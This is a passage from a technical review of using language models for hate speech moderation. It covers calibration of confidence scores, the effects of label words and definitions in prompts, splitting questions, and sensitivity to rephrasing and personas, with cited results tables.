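A score is calibrated if it can be read as a frequency, so that about 80% of the comments with a score of 0.8 are hateful. Researchers usually test the confidence of the verdict, which is 0.8 both for a "Yes" with a score of 0.8 and for a "No" with a score of 0.2. They sort the verdicts into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct verdicts. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

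error = Σ (verdicts in bin / all verdicts) × |share correct − average confidence|

Suppose 60 of 100 verdicts have an average confidence of 0.95 but only 75% of them are right, and the other 40 have an average confidence of 0.65 and 60% of them are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0.05, so the error is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.14.

*Don't Go To Extremes* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) compares token probabilities, repeated answers and stated confidence on implicit hate speech, meaning hate without slurs or swear words. It covers three models and three datasets. The table shows results for OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo on the hardest dataset, Latent Hatred, and the easiest, ToxiGen. AUROC here measures how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones.

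| GPT-3.5-Turbo | AUROC, Latent Hatred | AUROC, ToxiGen | Calibration error, Latent Hatred | Calibration error, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.580 | 0.788 | 0.054 | 0.144 |
| Repeated answers | 0.575 | 0.704 | 0.170 | 0.035 |
| Token probabilities | 0.667 | 0.959 | 0.151 | 0.045 |

Token probabilities had the highest AUROC for every model on every dataset. No method was best calibrated throughout, because each method's scores stayed in roughly the same range however hard the texts were. A low calibration error therefore depended partly on whether that range happened to match the models' accuracy. Stated confidence clustered between 0.7 and 0.8, which was close to the models' accuracy on Latent Hatred but too low for ToxiGen, where they were nearly always right. Repeated answers mostly agreed, giving confidence near 1, which was about right for ToxiGen but too high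 for Latent Hatred.

The models' stated confidences may also fall in this range because the models were imitating the examples in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues included six worked examples, with confidences of 60%, 70%, 90%, 70%, 60% and 90%, an average of 73%.

Models fine-tuned for moderation are still poorly calibrated. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine such models on 12 datasets, using the probabilities of label words such as "safe" and "unsafe". The lowest average calibration error was 14.4% for users' prompts and 11.4% for chatbots' responses. Several models, including Llama Guard 3, gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence. In Lek and colleagues' test, LLaDA-Guard had an average calibration error of 8.8%, compared with 13.8% for Qwen3Guard, a strong model that predicts the label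 directly. Weighing every word of a text may therefore improve calibration more than accuracy, at least after training.

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which makes the yes-probability harder to interpret. Once a model has written two sentences on why a post is hateful, it will almost certainly answer "Yes", and the probability of that answer mostly reflects the explanation. *ExPO-HM* (2025) measured this for hateful memes. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model with no training for the task, had a calibration error of 0.525 when it explained first, so its confidence was off by more than half the scale on average. Sampling several explanations and counting the verdicts would show some of the uncertainty that is not visible from a single explanation, but it would take more computation.

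Work from 2026 finds overconfidence in current models too. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a preregistered study, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that commercial models' confidence exceeds their accuracy on average. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, Wang, Deng and Yang (2026) had eight models rate texts on 14 properties that social scientists study, and counted a rating as correct if it was close enough to the human one. The calibration error of the models' stated confidence ranged from 0.34 to 0.54. For the four models that reveal token probabilities, using the probabilities of the tokens in the rating gave a lower error, from 0.18 to 0.23. But when the researchers asked those four models whether their own rating was correct and compared the probabilities of "True" and "False", the error ranged from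 0.36 to 0.69. This comparison gives the same kind of ratio as the yes-probability, so access to token probabilities does not guarantee good calibration.

*Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on moderation, having tested a zero-shot model on 142,658 comments. The model's AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.71 for a simple word-based method and 0.91 for a basic classifier trained on comments from the same source. When the model gave a comment a toxicity score of 0.97, on average only 49% of human raters called it toxic. Moderators may still be able to use these scores to rank the worst comments first, but a high score doesn't mean that nearly everyone would call the comment toxic.

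Stated confidence can be useful on easier material. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* collected it from current models on HateCheck, where each case has one clear answer. The AUROC of stated confidence for separating right verdicts from wrong ones was 0.93 for GLM-5.3-Flash and 0.90 for DeepSeek Flash, far higher than in any of Zhang and colleagues' tests. For MiniMax M3.1 Flash, the AUROC was only 0.78, and 84% of the model's errors had a stated confidence of 0.9 or more. A platform that sent only low-confidence verdicts to human reviewers would miss most of MiniMax's errors.

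Some of the miscalibration can be corrected afterwards. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a number fitted on labelled examples, which makes the confidence less extreme without changing the order of the comments. Contextual calibration, which needs no labels, measures the model's bias towards one answer when the prompt contains no real text, and subtracts it. Liu and colleagues found that contextual calibration worked better for users' prompts and temperature scaling for chatbots' responses. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, a more flexible correction fitted on labelled comments reduced the error on ordinary traffic from 0.33 to 0.13.

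Correcting the scores can also make them useless. Wang and colleagues used Platt scaling, a standard method, to bring calibration errors that often exceeded 0.4 below 0.03, but it did so largely by squeezing all the confidence scores towards the models' overall rate of correct answers. In the extreme case, if 4% of a platform's comments were hateful, a detector that gave every comment a score of 0.04 would be perfectly calibrated, but a moderator couldn't use the scores to decide which comment to read first.

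## Choosing the label and the definition in the question

However well calibrated a detector's score is, it is only as useful as the question behind it. If a moderator wants to remove racist comments but asks whether each text is "offensive", the model will flag plenty of ordinary swearing, and by the terms of the question it will be right. Replacing the label or adding a definition changes what the model has to decide, so some verdicts should change as a result. (Rewording that keeps the meaning can change verdicts too, but those changes are unwanted.)

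### Label words

Wang and Chang found that the choice of label made a large difference to the results of their reverse method, which compares the probabilities GPT-2 assigns to a text after a "toxic" and a "non-toxic" instruction. On HateXplain, instructions that mentioned ethnic slurs and insults to Black people gave a macro-F1 of 0.54, compared with 0.43 for "hatespeech" and 0.39 for "offensive or toxic content". Only the first beat guessing, which would give 0.50. Wang and Chang think "ethnic slur" helped because it implies that the victim is a group, which GPT-2 apparently did not associate with "hatespeech".

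Wang and Chang wrote the best of these prompts after studying the datasets, an advantage that a moderator would not have. They noticed that the hate speech in HateXplain consisted mainly of ethnic slurs, especially against Black people, and wrote the prompt to match. The same prompt would probably do worse on a forum where women receive most of the abuse, and without labelled posts a moderator could not know which prompt to choose. Some of the gain may also come from a mismatch in the winning pair, because the non-toxic instruction ruled out "toxic content", a phrase that was not in the toxic instruction.

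Direct questions were less successful. On the Social Bias Inference Corpus, the best one asked whether the text exhibits "intentional offensiveness or toxicity" and scored 0.55. A question about "very hateful, aggressive, disrespectful language" scored 0.47. One that listed six adjectives, from "rude" to "disrespectful", scored 0.35 because it pushed GPT-2 towards the wrong label. A longer question is evidently not always more precise, since six near-synonyms still don't specify where offensive language begins.

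Schick and colleagues compared four descriptions of toxicity in their self-diagnosis question. With the shortest, "toxic language", the smaller models did no better than chance. The larger ones did reasonably well, so they must have picked up some idea of what "toxic" means from their training text. The default description, "rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language", came from Perspective API, which also supplied the labels. The researchers therefore expected this description and a fuller version of Perspective API's definition to work best. Both beat the alternatives for the two T5 models. For the smaller models, "offensive, abusive or hateful language" worked better, although it departs from the definition behind the labels. The choice made little difference for GPT2-XL.

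The widest comparison of label words is in *Respectful or Toxic?* by Plaza-del-Arco, Nozza and Hovy (2023), who used eight datasets. They put "This text is" after each post and checked which of two words the model gave a higher probability of coming next. They tried five words for the hateful side ("harmful", "abusive", "offensive", "hateful" and "toxic") and five for the other ("respectful", "kind", "polite", "neutral" and "positive"), making 25 pairs. The models were BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, older systems that fill gaps in a text. The table shows averages over models and datasets for three of the pairs.

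| Label pair | F1, non-hateful class | F1, hateful class | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| respectful / toxic | 27.3 | 58.2 | 42.7 |
| positive / hateful | 34.6 | 48.8 | 41.7 |
| positive / offensive | 19.4 | 63.9 | 41.7 |

The pair "respectful" and "toxic" had the highest average, but only by about a point, and it did not score highest on any of the eight datasets. In the last two rows, replacing "hateful" with "offensive" did not change macro-F1, but it raised F1 for hateful posts by 15 points and lowered F1 for harmless posts by 15. The label mostly changed which errors the models made, a difference that macro-F1 alone does not show.

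Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues then gave the winning pair to two models trained to follow instructions, mT0 and Flan-T5. Flan-T5 scored between 54 and 83 and beat a fine-tuned classifier on three of the eight datasets. To limit computation, they didn't try other label pairs on these models, so it's unknown how much the choice of labels contributed. Flan-T5's training had included toxic language detection, which may have made "toxic" an unusually good choice for it. The score of 83 also came from a dataset in which the researchers had merged hateful and offensive tweets into one class, which "toxic" describes better than "hateful".

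### Adding a definition

A prompt that gives only a label doesn't specify what the label means. The obvious remedy is to add a definition, and Melis and colleagues ran the most systematic test of whether this works. They wrote a fixed phrase for nearly all of the 14 components they had found in published definitions, leaving out examples and references to laws. The basic definition combined the four most common components: content that conveys malevolent intentions, towards a group or individual, because of characteristics that members of the group share. They then added other phrases to it, always with the same wording, so any two definitions differed only in which components they contained.

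They tested three fairly small models, Llama-3 (8 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and Flan-T5-XL, on HateCheck and two other datasets. *Learning from the Worst* contains texts that annotators wrote to fool a classifier, and *Measuring Hate Speech* contains real comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. The prompt gave the definition and the text, and told the model to answer 1 if the text was hate speech and 0 if not. For comparison, they also ran the prompt without a definition and with each dataset's own definition.

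| Macro-F1 | No definition | Dataset's own definition | Best of 17 assembled definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **HateCheck** | | | |
| Llama-3 | 84.8 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| Mistral | 78.6 | 75.1 | 81.7 |
| Flan-T5 | 72.2 | 76.0 | 76.3 |
| **Learning from the Worst** | | | |
| Llama-3 | 72.1 | 73.9 | 74.2 |
| Mistral | 56.1 | 53.8 | 62.2 |
| Flan-T5 | 61.0 | 62.4 | 64.2 |
| **Measuring Hate Speech** | | | |
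| Llama-3 | 75.9 | 74.2 | 74.7 |
| Mistral | 79.1 | 77.1 | 78.2 |
| Flan-T5 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 75.5 |

The dataset's own definition raised the score in four of the nine combinations and lowered it in five. The generally better scores in the last column come from the best of 17 attempts, picked after all of them were scored on the test texts, so a moderator writing one definition in advance can't expect to do as well. Even with this selection, the assembled definitions scored lower than using no definition in three of the nine combinations.

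Llama-3's eight-point drop on HateCheck is the most striking result, but Melis and colleagues suspect that HateCheck had leaked into the model's training data. If so, the score of 84.8 partly reflects memorization, and the drop is weak evidence about definitions. Flan-T5 is the only one of the three models that they could be certain had not seen any of these datasets, and the only one that did better with the dataset's own definition every time. That fits the leakage explanation, though Flan-T5 also had the most room for improvement on HateCheck.

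A definition can make a model's answers more consistent even when it makes them less accurate. The researchers ran each prompt three times at a temperature above zero and counted how often a model gave the same answer in all three runs. Adding the dataset's own definition raised this share in all nine combinations, for example from 58% to 65% for Flan-T5 on *Learning from the Worst*.

### Trading one kind of error for another

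Adding a definition moved false positives and missed hateful texts in opposite directions, which the overall scores don't show. Llama-3 already flagged too many harmless texts without a definition. With one, it flagged even more but missed fewer hateful texts. Mistral tended to miss hateful texts, and a definition mainly reduced its false positives. For both models, the definition tended to reduce the kind of error they were already better at avoiding.

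Two of the added sentences show this more clearly. One stated that hate speech can be implicit and can use irony, stereotypes or misinformation. The other excluded even offensive attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions. The table gives Mistral's error rates on three groups of HateCheck cases. All the definitions in the table also listed characteristics such as race and religion.

| Mistral's error rate | No definition | With implicit hate | With exceptions | With both |
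|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless cases that resemble hate | 34.8% | 28.4% | 23.3% | 26.0% |
| Hate with altered spelling | 20.8% | 19.8% | 29.2% | 24.2% |
| Hate phrased indirectly, or as a question or opinion | 18.8% | 15.7% | 27.1% | 21.8% |

As intended, the exceptions cut false positives on the harmless cases by a third. But Mistral also stopped flagging some hateful texts that the exceptions didn't cover, including ones that differed from plain hate only in their spelling. The exceptions seem to have acted partly as a general hint to flag less. The sentence about implicit hate lowered all three error rates, which is why Mistral's best definitions on HateCheck and *Learning from the Worst* both included it.

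Llama-3 responded differently to the same sentence. Its error rate on indirect hate was already low and fell from 1.7% to 0.4%, but its error rate on harmless cases that resemble hate rose from 48% to 67%. A moderator should therefore check which error a model makes more often before deciding what to add to the prompt.

A definition that seems to make detection worse on HateCheck could still be worth using on a real forum, because the number of errors of each kind, like precision, depends on how common hate is. About 68% of the texts in these three tests were hateful. Suppose a forum has 1,000 comments, of which 40 are hateful, and adding a definition lowers the share of harmless comments flagged by 5 percentage points but raises the share of hateful comments missed by 10 points. The detector would wrongly flag 48 fewer harmless comments and miss four more hateful ones. On a test set with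 680 hateful and 320 harmless texts, the same definition would lead it to wrongly flag 16 fewer and miss 68 more.

### Definitions with other and newer models

Results from other groups are just as mixed. In *Probing LLMs for hate speech detection*, Roy, Harshavardhan and colleagues (2023) asked three models to sort HateXplain posts into hateful, offensive and normal. Defining the three labels raised macro-F1 from 0.39 to 0.49 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, but lowered it from 0.45 to 0.37 for text-davinci-003, a closely related OpenAI model. On the Latent Hatred dataset, definitions raised the scores of all three models by 0.03 to 0.06.

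Defining the harmless class as well may help. According to *Leveraging the Potential of Prompt Engineering for Hate Speech Detection* (2025), a definition of hate speech alone barely improved the results of Llama-2-7B, an older Meta model that was strongly biased towards answering "hate speech". When the prompt also defined non-hate speech, F1 rose by 7% on average. Telling a model that flags too much what it should not flag is sensible, but the exceptions in Mistral's prompt had a similar purpose and also had a drawback.

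Bateni's (2026) bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Tailoring In-Context Learning Techniques for Definition-Based Hate Speech Detection*, compared definitions on HateCheck with three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. HateCheck's own definition raised Gemma-2's zero-shot macro-F1 from 75.0 to 82.5, left Qwen2.5's at 83.1 and changed Llama-3.2's by 0.2 points. A second version, which broke the definition down into criteria such as the target group and the possible consequences, did slightly worse than the first for every model. When the prompt included labelled examples, adding a definition lowered the score in 17 of 18 comparisons, mostly by a point or two, presumably because the examples had already shown the models what HateCheck counts as hateful.

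Adding definitions did not reliably improve the verdicts of stronger models. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol and six "decision models", which take a text, a question and a list of permitted answers and return a score for each answer. It used the same three datasets as Melis and colleagues, plus HateXplain. Adding a dataset's definition and descriptions of its labels changed up to 28% of a model's verdicts. Across all pairings of a model with a dataset, agreement with the human labels improved significantly in 29% and got significantly worse in just as many.

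So definitions do change the models' answers, but often move them further from the labels. One reason may be that annotators don't always apply the definition they are given, so a model that follows it will score worse. This is plausible for real comments. For HateXplain, Paschalides and colleagues couldn't confirm which definition the annotators had used, and had to take one from an older dataset. But annotator inconsistency doesn't explain the drops on HateCheck, whose cases Röttger and colleagues wrote to fit their definition. A model that gets worse on those cases when given the definition is misapplying it, unless its earlier score came from memorized cases.

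*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) suggests that this is because a model already has its own concept of toxicity and keeps using it. The study tested nine models, including DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, on five datasets with different definitions of toxic or hateful text. The researchers collected the errors that the models made when the prompt contained only the label, then tried adding definitions or examples, or optimizing the prompt automatically. These changes corrected only 34.8% of the errors. Errors made with high stated confidence were the hardest to correct.

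They also gave the models wrong definitions on purpose, such as a definition of hate speech for a dataset about disruptive behaviour in online games. The verdicts shifted towards the wrong definition, but the models' stated confidence did not drop. A platform that pasted an outdated policy into its prompt therefore could not detect the mistake from the confidence scores.

Casanova and colleagues propose a check that needs no labelled comments. They asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, and measured how similar the explanation was to the dataset's definition. Models whose explanations were closer tended to be more accurate on that dataset, with a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between datasets. The check is too weak to replace a test on labelled comments, because similarity accounts for only about 17% of the remaining variation in accuracy,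 but it could help someone decide which of several models to test first.

Naming a group in the definition doesn't guarantee that the model will detect hate against it. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* found that HateCheck's definition did not close a gap in detecting hate against women, even though it lists sex and gender identity. Leaving a group out had a more predictable effect, because the models treated a characteristic missing from the list as excluded.

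### Splitting the question

With a definition, the model has to consider several conditions at once. The alternative is to ask about each condition separately and combine the answers with a fixed rule. *Hypothesis Engineering for Zero-Shot Hate Speech Detection* (Goldzycher and Schneider, 2022) did this with an entailment model, which predicts whether one statement follows from another. For example, "A man is playing the guitar on stage" entails "Someone is making music", contradicts "The stage is empty", and is neutral towards "The man is famous". To detect hate speech, the researchers gave the model the comment as the first statement and "That contains hate speech." as the second. They ignored the neutral option and flagged the comment if entailment was at least as probable as contradiction.

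The model, BART-large, had learned entailment from general English sentence pairs and had no training in hate speech detection, yet it classified 79.4% of HateCheck correctly. The researchers chose that statement because it scored highest on HateCheck, almost 13 points above the worst one they tried. BART-large evidently flagged hostility regardless of its target, since it wrongly flagged 92% of the abuse aimed at individuals for reasons unrelated to their group and 89% of the abuse aimed at unprotected groups such as professions.

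Goldzycher and Schneider therefore added seven more statements, such as "This text is about women." and "This text is about immigrants." If the model rejected all seven, the verdict changed from hateful to harmless.

| Share of HateCheck cases judged correctly | One statement | With the target check |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse of individuals | 8% | 79% |
| Abuse of unprotected groups | 11% | 95% |
| Hate expressed with a slur | 85% | 71% |
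| Hate with letters replaced by digits or symbols | 93% | 80% |
| All cases | 79% | 83% |

The check can only turn a "yes" into a "no", so it removes false positives but can't catch additional hate. It fails when the model doesn't detect that a protected group is involved, for instance because the group's name is misspelled. A slur often identifies the group without naming it, which probably explains the losses in the third row. The result also somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the seven statements name exactly the seven groups in HateCheck's templates. On a real forum, the method could miss hate against any group not on the list.

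Three further checks were less generally useful. The first removed any quotation, tested whether the quotation was hateful, and then tested the statement "This text supports [X]", with X standing for the quotation. It raised accuracy from 0% to 100% on cases that quote hate to condemn it, but had no effect on ETHOS. The second tested the statement "This text is about myself." to recognize reclaimed slurs. It raised accuracy on them from 33% to 65%, but also labeled some implicit hate as not hateful. The third looked for comparisons with rats, apes or insects and made almost no difference to the cases it was designed for.

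With all the checks together, accuracy rose to 87.3% on HateCheck and from 69.6% to 79.6% on ETHOS. ETHOS is the fairer test because the researchers had designed the checks around errors on HateCheck. Almost all of the gain on ETHOS came from the target check, which used characteristics such as race and religion instead of the seven groups. It brought a model with no training in hate speech detection within a point of DistilBERT fine-tuned on ETHOS. Each added statement requires another run of the model, so a detector with ten statements needs about ten times as much computation as one with a single statement.

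Roy and colleagues instead told the model which group a post was about. On HateXplain, this raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's macro-F1 from 0.39 to 0.52 and text-davinci-003's from 0.45 to 0.57, but lowered Flan-T5's from 0.59 to 0.55. The target came from human annotators, and a detector would not have that information for new comments. For Latent Hatred, the prompt listed the target of every harmless post as "none", which practically revealed the label.

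In a more realistic version, the model had to name the target itself along with its verdict. GPT-3.5-Turbo's score on HateXplain still improved, to 0.50, but text-davinci-003's dropped to 0.38. On Latent Hatred, text-davinci-003 gained the most, from 0.36 to 0.47. Combining this request with a definition brought no further improvement. Knowing the target helps some models, but asking them to name it doesn't reliably produce the same benefit.

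Splitting the question seems much less useful with current models than it used to be. Paschalides and colleagues divided each dataset's definition into separate questions, such as whether a text targets people for a protected characteristic and whether it is abusive, then combined the answers with a fixed rule. The models also received the full definition, whether or not the question was split.

| Macro-F1 | Learning from the Worst | Measuring Hate Speech | HateXplain | HateCheck |
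|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, one question | 85.8 | 69.1 | 67.7 | 97.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, several questions | 85.1 | 62.7 | 62.2 | 95.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol, one question | 89.7 | 68.2 | 77.6 | 97.6 |
| GPT-6 Sol, several questions | 89.5 | 68.3 | 72.0 | 97.8 |

Luna did worse on all four datasets when the question was split into several. Sol did worse on HateXplain and about the same on the rest. Across all the models, splitting the question significantly improved the result in 20% of comparisons and worsened it in about 37%. Small models' scores could change greatly in either direction. One model with 2 billion parameters rose from 22 to 58 on *Measuring Hate Speech*, and another of the same size fell from 73 to 39 on HateCheck.

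Part of the problem is the rule that combines the answers. If a text counts as hateful only when two answers are both "yes", and the model gets each right for 95% of hateful texts, it will catch only about 90% of them, assuming the mistakes are independent. For BART-large, the benefit of separate questions outweighed this loss because its answers had hardly depended on the target before. GPT-6 Sol scores nearly 98 on HateCheck with a single question, so it has no such weakness to correct. Separate answers may still be useful because they show a moderator whether the model flagged a comment for its target or its tone.

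### Rewriting a vague question

Suppose a forum's moderators have been using the prompt "Is the following text hateful? Answer yes or no." The model has to decide for itself whether "hateful" covers swearing, threats against an individual, or contempt for a political party. A more precise version could read:

> Does the following text attack, demean or threaten people because of their race, religion, nationality, immigration status, caste, sex, gender identity, sexual orientation or disability? Count indirect attacks, such as stereotypes and sarcasm. Do not count insults or threats made for other reasons, criticism of ideas, or text that quotes an attack to condemn it. Answer yes or no.

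Each addition should change the verdict on a particular kind of comment.

| Added words | Example of a comment affected | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| "attack, demean or threaten" | "Civil rights movement for transgendered people" | No, because it names a group without attacking it |
| "because of their race, religion…" | "Death to all capitalists" | No, because capitalists are not on the list |
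| "immigration status, caste" | An insult aimed at people of a lower caste | Yes, although many definitions omit caste |
| "Count indirect attacks" | "We shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women" | Yes, because it implies that women are less qualified |
| "insults or threats made for other reasons" | "You look like you kill bees for fun" | No, because the insult has nothing to do with a group |
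| "criticism of ideas" | "This church's teaching on divorce is cruel" | No, because it criticizes a doctrine and not the believers |
| "quotes an attack in order to condemn it" | "If you say 'I hate gay people,' then you are a bigot!" | No, because the writer rejects the quoted words |

Some of these answers are policy choices. A forum that wants to ban calls for violence against anyone would have to say so in the prompt, or ask a second question about threats. The prompt also doesn't mention reclaimed slurs, which need their own rule.

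The table describes the intended effect of each wording, but the experiments with Llama-3 and Mistral suggest that the actual effect will sometimes differ. The moderators should therefore add one clause at a time and run each version on the same labelled comments, counting false positives and false negatives separately. They also need comments whose classification the new clause should not change. To check the exception for criticism of ideas, for example, they could pair the remark about the church's teaching with one that calls the church's members vermin. If the new clause stops the model from flagging either remark, it exempts abuse of people as well as criticism of ideas.

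## Measuring how far rephrasing changes the verdict

If the moderators add a clause to their prompt and 15 of 200 verdicts change, the clause may be responsible, but some of those verdicts might also have changed if they had only reworded the question. To judge the clause's effect, they need to know how often verdicts change when they reword the prompt without changing its meaning.

### Layout, answer words and order

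Schick and colleagues tested how rephrasing affects self-diagnosis by altering the template and measuring each model's average accuracy over the six attributes. Accuracy changed little when they replaced the answer words "Yes" and "No" with "yes" and "no" or with "true" and "false", or when they swapped individual words in the question. Removing the quotation marks around the text lowered accuracy slightly, presumably because the marks had made clear that "the above text" meant all of it.

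Removing the labels "Question:" and "Answer:" did much more harm, severely reducing accuracy for almost all the models even though the question itself stayed the same. This is probably because GPT-2 and T5, like GPT-3, had learned only to continue or complete text, and "Yes" or "No" is a less obvious continuation without "Answer:" before it. Larger models were somewhat steadier overall. The experiment measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show how many individual verdicts changed.

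The position of the question can matter too. Mu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating Prompt Complexity for Zero-Shot Classification*, had two models sort 3,380 tweets into offensive and non-offensive. Moving the instruction from before the tweet to after it lowered the accuracy of OpenAssistant-LLaMA, an open 30-billion-parameter model, from 69.8% to 56.0%, but raised GPT-3.5's from 70.4% to 72.9%. A rule such as "put the question last" may therefore not carry over from one model to another.

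Some detectors ask the model to answer with a letter instead of a word, for example A for "flag" and B for "do not flag". *Safety-Flag* (2026), a general content moderation benchmark, swapped the letters and, in a separate test, reworded the policy. The table shows the share of harmless texts flagged, then the share of harmful texts missed.

| Model and test set | Original prompt | Letters swapped | Policy reworded |
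|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, XSTest | 97% / 0% | 33% / 3% | 49% / 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, XSTest | 21% / 0% | 16% / 3% | 24% / 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Ethics | 26% / 6% | 4% / 46% | 30% / 6% |

With the original prompt, Llama flagged nearly every harmless text, so anyone who tested only that prompt would have concluded that the model was useless for moderation. Swapping the answer letters took Gemma from flagging too much to missing almost half of the harmful texts. Qwen's verdicts changed much less. These are fairly small models from 2024, but the test takes little compute and can be run on any detector that uses answer letters.

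### The same question in other words

An early experiment with GPT-3.5 shows that accuracy can be a poor measure of changed verdicts. In *Can LLMs assist humans in assessing online misogyny?*, Morbidoni and Sarra (2023) used 1,303 Reddit posts, 129 of which experts had labelled misogynistic. They started with "Is the following post misogynistic?" and had GPT-3.5 write six variations, such as "Is this post expressing misogynistic views?"

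Accuracy stayed between 86% and 90% for all seven questions, but a program that never flagged anything would score 90% on these posts. Recall ranged more widely, from 65% to 81%. Morbidoni and Sarra compared the verdicts themselves using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The lowest value, 0.74, was between the original question and one about "contempt or prejudice towards women". By a rough calculation, GPT-3.5 answered those two questions differently on 7% to 11% of the posts, depending on how the researchers counted posts for which it gave no clear answer.

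Part of this difference may be legitimate, since a post can express prejudice without being misogynistic. But the variation quoted above and "Is this post conveying misogynistic opinions?" mean practically the same thing, and the kappa between their verdicts was 0.94. When the researchers ran the original question five times at a temperature of 1, the average kappa between runs was 0.96. Replacing a few words with synonyms changed the verdicts at least as much as rerunning the same question did.

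The request for a short answer had an effect as well. With "(yes/no)" after the original question, GPT-3.5 gave no clear answer for 17% of the posts. A stricter instruction that allowed only "Yes" or "No" reduced this to 4%, but also lowered recall from 77% to 70%. (An instruction to keep to the permitted labels had lowered GPT-3's recall on sexist comments too.)

Mu and colleagues tried five near-synonyms for the label on their tweets. GPT-3.5's accuracy ranged from 64.1% with "toxic" to 73.9% with "hateful", and OpenAssistant-LLaMA's from 58.1% with "derogatory" to 75.6% with "hateful". Because these words differ in meaning, the ranges reflect both prompt sensitivity and differences in what the model was asked.

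### Splitting the variation into its parts

Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, examined which features of a prompt matter most and how much of the variation would remain with a fixed prompt. Testing one change at a time doesn't show either. They used eight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, four from Google's Gemma 3 family and four from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family.

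The researchers used 13,320 English texts about ten groups, with 666 hateful and 666 harmless texts for each group. The prompt named the group and asked whether the text was hate speech against it. They computed a probability of "hate" for each text the same way as in self-diagnosis.

The prompts used ten wordings of the instruction and six options for the introductory context. The researchers ran the models either without a persona or with one of five political personas: libertarian left, libertarian right, authoritarian left, authoritarian right and centrist. Each persona had a short and a long form, with five wordings of each.

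With the ten target groups, this makes 6,000 possible prompts for each persona. The researchers tested 300 for each persona and 300 without one, using Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the sample evenly over the options. Each of the ten instruction wordings therefore appears in about 30 of each 300 prompts, combined with many different contexts and groups. Averaging over everything else then gives an estimate of each instruction's effect. If there were only two wordings, and a model's average hate probabilities were 0.40 with one and 0.60 with the other, the standard deviation due to wording would be 0.10.

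The researchers then split the variation as follows:

total variance = average variance with the prompt held fixed + variance between prompts

variance between prompts = Σ variance due to each factor + unexplained remainder

They call the first part of the total "intrinsic blur". For a yes-or-no answer, its variance for a single text is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of "hate". The variance is highest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5. At p = 0.95 the standard deviation is only 0.22. Blur measures how evenly the model's probability is split between the two answers when the prompt stays the same. It does not measure accuracy, since a model that gave every harmless text a hate probability of 0.99 would have very little blur.

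| Source of variation in the probability of "hate" | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Intrinsic blur | 0.20 to 0.37 |
| Instruction wording, Gemma 3 1B | 0.22 |
| Instruction wording, the other seven models | 0.06 to 0.10 |
| Political persona, persona wording, context | 0.02 to 0.14 each |

Blur was the largest component, and no single feature of the prompt dominated. All the effects were statistically significant, but with so many predictions even a tiny effect would be, so their size is more informative. An effect of 0.10 would rarely change the verdict on a text scored 0.95, but could easily change it for one scored 0.45.

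The analysis probably understates how often verdicts change, because Debevc and colleagues averaged the probability of "hate" over many texts for each prompt before comparing prompts. If a new wording raises one text's score by 0.3 and lowers another's by 0.3, the average stays the same, even though both verdicts may have changed. The hate speech experiment also did not test the order of the options or the answer letters, which made a large difference in *Safety-Flag*.

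In the same study, the researchers also gave the models a political questionnaire. In the larger models, lowering the temperature left the total variation in the results about the same, because the answers became less random but depended more on small changes to the prompt. Setting the temperature to zero, as is commonly advised, makes the model always choose the most probable answer (greedy decoding), which can make a detector look steadier than it is. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.51, the model will answer "Yes" every time until a new wording lowers the probability to 0.49.

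### Giving the model a persona

The questionnaire was the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements and places respondents on two scales from −10 to +10. Personas had a large effect on the scores. Gemma 3 12B scored −2.73 on the economic scale without a persona, +6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire economics and −7.42 as a Marxist. Political personas seem to have changed the hate speech verdicts much less. The personas and their wording each contributed a standard deviation of at most 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1.

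Personality types had a much larger effect in an earlier study. In *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) assigned each of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types in turn to four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, then asked, "Is this text hate speech?" They compared Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts on 20,620 tweets between every pair of types. The verdicts differed on 8% of the tweets for the closest pair and on 63% for the most distant pair, ENFP and ESFP, even though those two types differ in only one letter.

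The model's scores for "yes" and "no" explain that last figure. With the ESFP persona, Qwen2.5-7B scored "yes" above "no" for every tweet, so it flagged all of them. With the ENFP persona, the two scores were nearly equal and leaned slightly towards "no". The ESFP persona mainly pushed the model towards answering "yes" whatever the tweet said, rather than changing how it judged particular tweets.

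The tweets used also help explain why this result differs so much from that of Debevc and colleagues. People had labelled all of them either hate speech or merely offensive, so there were no plainly harmless ones on which the personas could easily agree. Yuan and colleagues also counted verdicts, while Debevc and colleagues compared average probabilities. Model size probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since the later study included models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and found only modest effects in those too.

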